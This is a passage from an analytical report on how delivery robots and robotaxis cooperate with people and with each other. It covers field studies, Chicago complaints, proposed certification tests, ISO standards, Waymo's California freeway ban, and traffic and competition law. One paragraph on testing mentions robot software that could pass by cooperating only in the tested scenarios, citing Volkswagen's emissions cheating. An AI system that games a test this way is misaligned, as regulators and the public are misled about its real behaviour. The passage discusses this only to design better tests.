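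Cheon and Shin found a similar pattern in more than 120 hours of fieldwork in two Seoul districts. When a person was in the way, the robots honked or played the message "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass." They silently went around dogs, signs, boxes and other robots. Cheon and Shin use the term "robot privilege" for the resulting expectation that people will yield.

Honking only at people, and not at boxes, makes sense if only the delivery counts, because people can move out of the way. Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to take advantage of cautious cars, but on these sidewalks the people usually gave way. Each person may lose only a second, which is less than the robot would lose by going around, but a robot that makes 300 people step aside on a busy trip takes a total of five minutes of their time.

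Some people step aside for the robots, and others do extra work to help them. A cargo driver in Seoul moved a cart at lunchtime because two robots always came through together. Restaurant staff carried food out to the robots, split large orders between them and answered repeated alerts from an app. The operator's employees followed the robots in ordinary clothes and hid while customers collected their orders. Some street workers still admired the robots for getting around on their own, so the extra work didn't always cause resentment.

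By the definition used earlier, this is cooperation only if it also benefits the people who make room for the robots. Operators argue that their robots replace polluting cars, which would benefit everyone on the street. That benefit depends on how many of the meals would otherwise have been delivered by car rather than by bicycle or on foot.

### Robots that offer help

Robots could help the people around them. *More than just a Tool* (Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) tested how people might react to this. Twelve participants wore virtual-reality headsets and walked on a treadmill through a simulated city for about 40 minutes. In the four kinds of situation they encountered, somebody needed a warning about an approaching vehicle, news of a road closure, help picking up rubbish, or help with a toddler who had wandered off. Participants watched people or robots help one another in half of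 the 16 scenes and could take part in the other half.

In interviews afterwards, half the participants were open to delivery robots having a social role. Seven thought robots should specialise in deliveries or at least put them first, and four thought robots should always follow human commands. Some expressed more than one of these views. Eleven participants had trouble communicating with the robots, and one doubted that a robot would understand if told that the road was blocked.

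This was a small pilot study, and all the participants worked for the Honda research institute that employs most of its authors. Nobody was waiting for a delivery, so the study can't show how much delay customers would accept. The four kinds of help would cause very different delays. A warning about a car takes a few seconds and may save a life, so few customers would object. Looking after a toddler could take ten minutes, and calling a human operator would probably be better for both the child and the customer.

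### Robots that ask for help

Delivery robots more often need help themselves. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and Tomitsch, 2024) draws on 177 TikTok videos of encounters with delivery robots and identifies three typical problems: a robot is stuck and needs a push, can't press the button at a crossing, or needs someone to clear its path. In the study, 17 people with relevant expertise acted out these scenes. Whoever played the robot sat in a wheeled cardboard box and was not allowed to speak. The players tried to get help by addressing passers-by, hinting at what they wanted to do, and displaying emotions.

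In a later field study, *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a real robot on a university campus in Sydney. They secretly steered it up to a puddle full of leaves, where it moved as if unsure whether to go on. A pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who looked through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help. The researchers wanted people to help out of curiosity, because an earlier study had found that people considered spoken requests impolite.

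Individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, roughly 13,000 people went by in that time, though the robot wasn't stuck the whole time. Adding a waving flag and then a beep didn't noticeably increase the number of helpers. Of 21 people who noticed the robot but walked on, nine hadn't realised it needed help. Another nine had realised, and five of these felt they shouldn't interfere with somebody else's property.

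Most of the helpers enjoyed it, and nobody had to help. Not every such favour is exploitation. If a push takes a passer-by 20 seconds and saves a technician a 15-minute trip, it is efficient, and people do similar things for strangers' cars.

When a passer-by helps a stuck robot, the operator saves a technician's time and pays the passer-by nothing. If 1,000 robots each need 30 seconds of help a day, strangers do more than eight hours of unpaid work a day, about as much as one full-time employee. An operator that can rely on this help has less reason to buy better wheels or avoid a kerb where its robots always get stuck.

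Asking for help burdens the public most clearly when the operator could have prevented the problem cheaply, or when people can't easily refuse. Passers-by can ignore a robot stuck on a lawn, but if one blocks the sidewalk and asks for a push, a wheelchair user has to either move it, if they can, or turn back. The operator should then send someone promptly, whether or not a passer-by might help. It could also record every rescue by a member of the public as a fault, so that its engineers learn about the problem.

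### Sharing what the robots detect

Delivery robots pass the same broken slabs and badly parked scooters every day, and reporting them would be an easy way to help others. Through a partnership with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind and partially sighted people, Coco's robots report obstacles to the app, and users can mark them as cleared. The service began in Helsinki with a European Union grant and now covers Los Angeles, Chicago, Miami and Jersey City, according to POWER Orlando. This is closer to cooperation than most of what happens on sidewalks, because the robots and the app's users each contribute information that the other can use. The app would be even more useful if it also showed where the robots were parked.

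Washington, D.C. and West Hollywood are working with robot companies to track sidewalk problems and raise revenue. But better information may not lead to many more repairs. Bridgford said that missing sidewalks, poor kerb ramps and lack of maintenance were the biggest barriers in the earlier trials, and cities often know about these problems already. If a city has a list of 2,000 defects and money to fix 200, a longer list only helps it choose which ones to fix.

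Robots collect information mainly where they have customers, and they may avoid the worst sidewalks. Wider service could reduce this bias. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports an expansion to three neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents.

The risk to privacy depends on what data the robot sends. To report a broken slab, the robot needs to send only the place, the time and the type of defect, so it could delete the picture. But video has many other uses, including training AI. Two lawsuits filed in Chicago in October 2026 accuse Coco and Serve of scanning customers' faces and hands without consent and sharing the data, and of scanning people on the sidewalk. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* that both companies deny the claims. Coco says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago, and Serve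 says its systems are not designed to identify people.

Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, calls the data its robots collect "completely anonymized". Removing faces helps, but someone who leaves the same house in the same wheelchair every morning may still be recognisable. Pedestrians can't easily opt out of a robot's cameras the way customers can decide not to order from one.

The companies can collect information about sidewalks at little extra cost, but somebody has to pay for the repairs. As a hypothetical example, a fee of 10 cents on each of 500,000 deliveries a year would raise $50,000, enough to replace 100 slabs at $500 each. The repairs would also give something back to the pedestrians who make room for the robots. However, a city that relies on the money may hesitate to restrict the robots when they cause trouble.

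### Complaints, collisions and replies

Chicago has seen some of the strongest opposition. Josh Robertson, a resident, started a petition asking the city to pause its robot trial and publish findings on safety and disability access. It had more than 3,700 signatures by spring 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026). The petition's website, *Chicago sidewalks are for people*, reported in February that over 900 people had used its incident form. Some described collisions, blocked paths or problems with access, but others only expressed concerns about surveillance, so the total is not a count of accidents.

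One resident, Anthony Jonas, needed stitches after stumbling over a robot and hitting his eyelid on its flag. Serve and Coco replied that they follow the city's rules and review all evidence, including video, and that their robots go no faster than 5 miles an hour and slow down near pedestrians (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Low speed reduces the force of a collision, but people can still trip over a robot or find their way blocked. In Los Angeles, a cyclist suffered a head injury and a broken collarbone, according to the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports.

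In March 2026, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each smashed the glass of a Chicago bus shelter within days of each other. Nobody was hurt. Three of the Serve robot's sensors had failed at once, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. Hansen called Coco's crash "rare" and "isolated" in Government Technology. An operator said it was the first such incident in more than 1 million miles of deliveries, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*.

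One crash or none in a million miles is limited evidence that a company's delivery robots are safe. Robots that average three crashes per million miles would still have a one in five chance of recording no more than one in their first million. Crash counts also leave out people whom a robot blocked without touching.

Opinions of delivery robots vary between places. WBEZ reported that when the companies wanted to expand across Chicago's 1st Ward, 83.7% of residents who answered a survey strongly disagreed, and the alderman refused to allow it. But Mayor Brandon Johnson sees a clear need for such deliveries. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official who runs the city's programme says complaints are infrequent.

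The petition and the lack of complaints are both poor measures of harm. A petition attracts people who are already angry, while a wheelchair user who finds the path blocked and turns back may never report it. The robots' sensors could provide better evidence, since they can measure the space around the machine. Operators could publish how often, and for how long, a robot left less room than a wheelchair needs.

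## Testing, certifying and regulating cooperative behaviour

A city could make measurements like these a condition of the operators' permits. Loke would go further and require a robot to be certified as "pro-social and cooperative", at least for its main job and the kind of place it works in, before it may work in open public space. Loke imagines something like a driving test, partly in simulation. For example, a delivery robot might have to show that it and a cleaning robot make way for each other.

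Loke also suggests that a city run a platform from which robots download "cooperation rules". This could give robots the same conventions, which a certificate can't do. At the doorway described earlier, two robots with opposite conventions averaged 0.5 points each, though either could pass any test against copies of itself. If both had downloaded the same rule, they would have averaged 3.

The platform would need to give every rule a start time, because if one company's robots load a new rule at 9:00 and another's at 9:05, they follow opposite rules for five minutes. Each rule would also need an expiry date, or a robot that loses its connection could follow an old rule for weeks. The rules help only if the robots obey them, so a city would still need to test the robots.

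### Two robots in a passage

Suppose a tester wants to know whether delivery robots from makers A and B cooperate. In each of 300 trials, one robot from each maker starts at opposite ends of a passage 20 metres long and 1.1 metres wide. Each robot is 0.6 metres wide, so they can't pass each other. Meanwhile, volunteers come and go on foot, with pushchairs and in wheelchairs. The pass marks below are invented, and a city would have to choose its own.

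| What the tester measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Deadlock | The robots never block the passage for more than 20 seconds |
| Delay to pedestrians | Under 1 second on average, and never more than 10 seconds for anyone |
| Unequal yielding | When both robots arrive together, each gives way 40% to 60% of the time |
| A partner that doesn't cooperate | No contact, the passage clear within 30 seconds, and no exploiting a partner that always yields |

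A pair of robots that deadlocks 1% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 300 test runs without a deadlock. If the two fleets meet in narrow places 1,000 times a day, a 1% rate means ten blocked passages a day. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester would need about 30,000 runs, which is practical only in simulation.

The 10-second limit for pedestrians is based on the size of the passage. A wheelchair can't get past a robot in the passage, and a robot travelling at 5 miles an hour takes about 9 seconds to drive through. The limit gives a robot that is already inside time to finish, but doesn't allow for one that enters while somebody is waiting. The volunteers should walk as they normally would, because any robot would pass the test if everyone pressed themselves against the wall.

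Testing whether two machines yield equally often also takes many runs. In 20 simultaneous arrivals, each machine's share of the yielding would fall outside the 40% to 60% range about a quarter of the time even if the pair were perfectly fair, but in 300 arrivals it almost never would. The tester should also measure the time each machine loses, since A may yield by pausing for 2 seconds and B by reversing for 15. If the city gives medicine priority over lunch, the tester should compare the results with the city's rule rather than an even split.

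To test how a robot responds to a partner that doesn't cooperate, the tester replaces the partner with a dummy. In some runs the dummy never yields, in others it signals that it will wait and then enters, and in others it breaks down halfway. The robot being tested should back out each time, because pedestrians need the passage. But this creates an incentive to build robots that never yield. At the doorway, such a robot would get 4 points at every meeting and the certified robot only 2. The certified robot can't correct this without blocking the way, so it should record the encounter, and the city should withdraw the other robot's permit.

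A test dummy that always yields can reveal the opposite fault, where a robot gives way only when it has to. A robot with this fault will soon stop giving way to the dummy.

### What a passed test leaves open

Loke concedes that no test could cover every situation a robot might meet. If ten features of a street matter, such as the width of the path, the light and the number of people, and each has four possible values, there are about a million combinations. At a minute each, testing one pair of robots in all of them would take two years, and both makers would have changed their software long before then.

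A shorter list of scenarios is more practical to test, but software could pass by cooperating only in the listed cases. Engineers may cause this unintentionally by working on the cases they expect in the test, but sometimes it is fraud. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. Drawing scenarios at random from recordings of real streets would make both problems less likely, but the results would hold only while the streets and the other machines on them stayed much the same.

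Testing how a robot cooperates with other makers' machines is harder, because a lab has to test the machines together. Ten makers form 45 pairs. If each maker releases one update a month and the lab tests it with each of the other nine makers' robots, the lab runs 90 pair tests a month. The three-way deadlock in Austin in October suggests that labs should also test groups of three, and ten makers form 120 such groups.

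A shared, published convention would greatly reduce the work. Each maker could test its robots against the convention and a reference robot, and the lab would test a sample of real pairs to find cases where two makers had interpreted the convention differently. Telecoms engineers already hold events where rival companies connect their equipment and look for such faults. Robot makers could also give the lab sealed copies of their software, so that rivals could test against it without seeing the code, although enough tests would reveal something about how the software makes decisions.

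### Standards and permits for sidewalk robots

The international standard that should eventually cover such encounters hardly exists yet. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), usually cited as ISO/TR 4448-1, introduces a planned series on robots in public places. As a technical report, it explains the subject but sets no requirements.

Some of its definitions would suit Loke's proposals. A "TripPlan", an electronic message that gives a robot the schedule, map and rules for one trip, is nearly a downloadable cooperation rule. "Shy distance" is the minimum distance, set by an authority, that a robot must try to keep from bystanders. In the report's example, a robot may pass another robot at half this distance but may have to stay three times as far behind a person it is following.

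If a city set the shy distance at 1 metre, two robots 0.6 metres wide would need at least 1.7 metres to pass each other. On a 1.4-metre sidewalk, one would have to wait. This distance would therefore determine when robots must take turns, but not which one goes first.

An answer would presumably belong in the planned parts on access and behaviour. ISO received the proposal for Part 5, on robots' access to paths, in May 2024, and the part was still at the first stage in July 2026. Part 7, on how robots should behave on them, was at the same stage in December 2024.

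Part 3, which ISO registered as a project in May 2026, is further along. It concerns planning over middle distances, and its stated purpose is to correct "myopic" robots that plan only 2 to 3 seconds ahead and then make sudden corrections. At 5 miles an hour, a robot travels 6.7 metres in 3 seconds. If two robots entered the 20-metre passage from opposite ends at the same time, each would be more than 3 metres inside before their planned paths met, and one would have to reverse. Planning 10 seconds ahead would let one of them wait outside, so this standard could prevent some standoffs without mentioning cooperation.

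Principles proposed for the series would have gone further. According to Cities Today, they would require robots to give way to humans and "talk" to other machines. The requirement to talk comes closer than anything else in the series to a duty between machines, but a robot could meet it by announcing that it intends to go first.

In its 2024 report, ISO expects that cities with many automated vehicles will need systems, overseen by a traffic authority, to schedule kerbside stops across fleets. ISO also has a draft specification for reserving kerb space, which covers vehicles with and without drivers and includes rules for delays, cancellations and queues. Such a system could prevent two fleets from keeping a third out of station bays, provided that the third could book on the same terms.

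Meanwhile, cities are devising their own permits. In October 2025 the British government granted Milton Keynes £775,000 to develop RoboPASS, a licensing system for robots that do many kinds of work in public. Milton Keynes City Council's *Milton Keynes to become national robotics trailblazer* lists a consultancy and a committee of 15 regulators, standards bodies and infrastructure organisations as partners. The council hopes to produce a model for the whole country. According to the Open University's *Robots and the city*, the scheme covers street cleaning and infrastructure inspection as well as the city's delivery robots.

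That mixture makes RoboPASS a good place to try a test like the one above, since machines with different jobs and makers would share the same paths. The council's announcement covers when to let robots in but includes no rule for how they should behave towards one another. The city is also keen to promote robots and plans to attract more companies, so it has a reason to keep the licence easy to get.

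To trial its delivery robots in Stockholm, Starship needed a permit from the national transport agency, which judges traffic safety, and another from the city, which manages the streets. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) reports that the city's process involves many parties and has no clear internal guidelines. Swedish law classes the robots as motorised equipment, so if the city banned that class from very narrow streets, it would ban motorbikes too. The people involved in the trial also saw a need for machine-readable rules and some way to coordinate fleets as their numbers grow.

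That is some support for Loke's platform, but it is not entirely independent of the standard, because Bern Grush, who leads the ISO 4448 project, co-wrote the Stockholm paper. Grush's Urban Robotics Foundation also helped run the Boston workshop on robots in public places. The MassRobotics summary of the workshop recommends registering robots, reporting incidents with limited "black box" data, and setting rules by place, time and crowding. It also argues that robots should adapt to bystanders, not the other way round. A city could adopt all of this now, and it would need registration and data recording to identify a robot that never yields.

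### California takes Waymo off the freeway

Regulators of road vehicles have much stronger powers, and California used them in November 2026. On 9 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash ahead.

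California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson called the driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers in them. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo must show that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

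On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet. Waymo had no permanent fix for the freeway problem at the time, so it kept the cars off freeways. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo completed the fix for the junction problem on 6 November, after a crash in which a car had followed an officer's directions but something then hid the officer from view.

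The freeway recall also illustrates the limits of testing. Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June over construction zones, according to a letter from NHTSA. Eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) points out that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, three days before the incursion near Burlingame. Waymo presumably tested both fixes on the cases it knew about. Federal investigators are also examining why most of the cars' violations around stopped school buses came after Waymo said it had fixed that problem. None of this means the cars are dangerous overall, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents.

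Staying out of a closed lane is ordinary rule-following, but a traffic break depends on cooperation in the sense used here, because a driver could save time by slipping past while everyone is safer if nobody does. No sign or marking announces the break, so it works only if drivers recognise what the police are doing and join in. The DMV gave the construction zones as its main reason for the ban, and might not have imposed one for the traffic break alone. Still, a regulator has now restricted a fleet partly because one of its cars did not cooperate with people.

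Since 1 July 2026, police in California who see an automated car break a traffic rule have been able to send its company a notice, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials close off an area in an emergency, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it.

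The DMV's summary lists no duty toward another company's cars. Yet an order to leave an emergency zone would send several fleets toward the same exits at once, much as Coco's robots rerouted together in Chicago. The new rules require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised. If the DMV also asked whether another automated vehicle was in the way, it would learn how common standoffs are.

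### Whether any law makes machines cooperate with each other

Ordinary traffic law requires some cooperation from autonomous vehicles, because it applies whoever or whatever is driving. California bars drivers from entering a junction unless there is room on the far side, which is the cooperative choice at the crowded junction described earlier. On a hill too narrow for two vehicles to pass, it also requires the descending vehicle to give way and, if necessary, back up. That rule would settle a standoff between a Waymo and a Zoox on a narrow hill, but it doesn't apply on flat streets.

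Under German law, a driver with priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires this. The other driver may rely on that driver yielding only after the two have reached an understanding. People do this with a nod, but two robotaxis would have to exchange messages or use a movement that both companies' software recognised. The law doesn't define such messages or movements.

In January 2017 NHTSA proposed requiring all new American cars to carry radios that broadcast their position and speed. The proposal relied on a Wi-Fi-like technology, and in 2020 the communications regulator took away more than half of the radio band set aside for it. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023. In Europe, member states rejected the European Commission's rules for connected vehicles in 2019, in another dispute over radio technology. Those rules would not have required carmakers to fit radios.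 Both plans mainly concerned status messages and warnings, so neither would have made any car give way.

The United Nations rules on automated driving, which many countries outside the United States apply, concentrate on safety. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, lets a car drive itself on motorway-type roads. It originally limited the car to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car must obey traffic rules and avoid collisions that a competent driver could prevent. A broader draft on automated driving, which a UN working party sent forward in January 2026, relies on audits, a documented safety case, tests and monitoring on the road.

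UN Regulation 79, an older rule on steering, sets a numerical limit on how much a car may impose on others. It bars certain assisted lane changes if a car approaching in the next lane would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. A limit like this is easy to test and protects an automated car as well as a human driver. But it doesn't require the approaching car to open a gap.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027. The act does not require vehicles to cooperate with other machines. However, careful and competent drivers reverse to a passing place on a narrow lane, following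 the Highway Code, so the government could include such conduct in the principles without a new law.

The act will also require authorities that make traffic orders to supply them in digital form, which is a first step towards machine-readable rules. Special inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame. This approach suits failures between two companies' cars, since each car may have done what its maker intended.

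### Mandates, standards, charges, liability and voluntary agreements

Few buyers will pay for a radio while hardly any other cars have one, and a legal mandate would solve that problem. But if owners replaced a fifteenth of cars each year, only a third of cars would have radios after five years. The American proposal also shows the danger of choosing a technology too early. A mandate to follow a simple rule, such as first come, first served on narrow streets, would need no radios and could apply to robotaxis right away.

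Standards suit changing details better than laws do, because engineers can revise a message format more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Companies from several countries can also use the same standard. But ISO received the proposals for robots' access and behaviour in May 2024, and the access part had made no progress more than two years later. Standards are also voluntary unless a law or permit refers to them, and the companies with most at stake tend to send the most engineers to write them. A city could get quicker results by putting a short rule in its permits and replacing it when a good standard appears.

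Charges are probably the best way to limit cruising and empty driving. No regulator can decide whether a particular empty mile was worthwhile, but a company that pays for time on the street has a reason to work it out. In standoffs, however, charges could encourage dangerous manoeuvres. In one version of the narrow-street example, a company treated reversing among pedestrians as equivalent to 400 seconds of delay, so it preferred a 300-second deadlock. A charge for the deadlock equivalent to another 150 seconds of delay would make it reverse. If the company was right about the danger, the charge would clear the street by putting pedestrians at risk.

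Liability gives companies a reason to prevent injuries that regulators did not foresee. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new product liability rules explicitly cover software. They compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for delays. If a standoff delays 20 people for 5 minutes each and their time is worth $20 an hour, the total loss is about $33, too little for anyone to sue over. Liability can also make standoffs longer, since a car that stays put is less likely to hit anyone than one that reverses.

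Voluntary agreement would be the fastest option for robotaxis, since two or three companies could settle within weeks whose car reverses, and could change the rule if it worked badly. But a company could leave at any time, and newcomers and pedestrians would have had no say. If the agreement worked, a regulator could make it a permit condition after consulting the people it left out.

### When rivals may agree

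Competition law limits what companies can put in such an agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without considering any benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the gains. European Union law allows a restrictive agreement if it improves a product or service, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

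A rule about which car reverses should be legally safe under either system, because it doesn't affect prices and it helps both companies' passengers arrive sooner. Sharing planned paths for the next few seconds should also be fairly safe, but sharing them for the next half hour is riskier because it would reveal commercial plans. Pooling passengers could cut empty driving, but companies that also agreed on fares would be fixing prices. If Waymo and Tesla reduced standoffs by taking different halves of Austin, they would be dividing the market, even if traffic improved.

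Technical agreements can be illegal too. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over meetings about systems for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by reporting the collusion. The companies had agreed not to compete to clean exhaust better than the law required, partly by settling on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. Developing the technology together was legal. Robotaxi companies could make a similar mistake if they agreed, say, that none of their cars would wait more than 5 seconds for a pedestrian who hesitated. Agreeing on a minimum wait instead would leave each company free to be more courteous.

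The companies could lower the risk by publishing the rule, letting any fleet join on equal terms, and having a neutral body handle the data. Two fleets that held bays for each other outside a station would not be offering other fleets equal terms. American companies can also gain immunity if a state clearly authorises an arrangement and actively supervises it, so a yielding rule that the DMV had adopted and monitored would be safer than the same rule in a private contract. A regulator that simply approved whatever the fleets proposed would not give them immunity and would do little to protect anyone else on the street.
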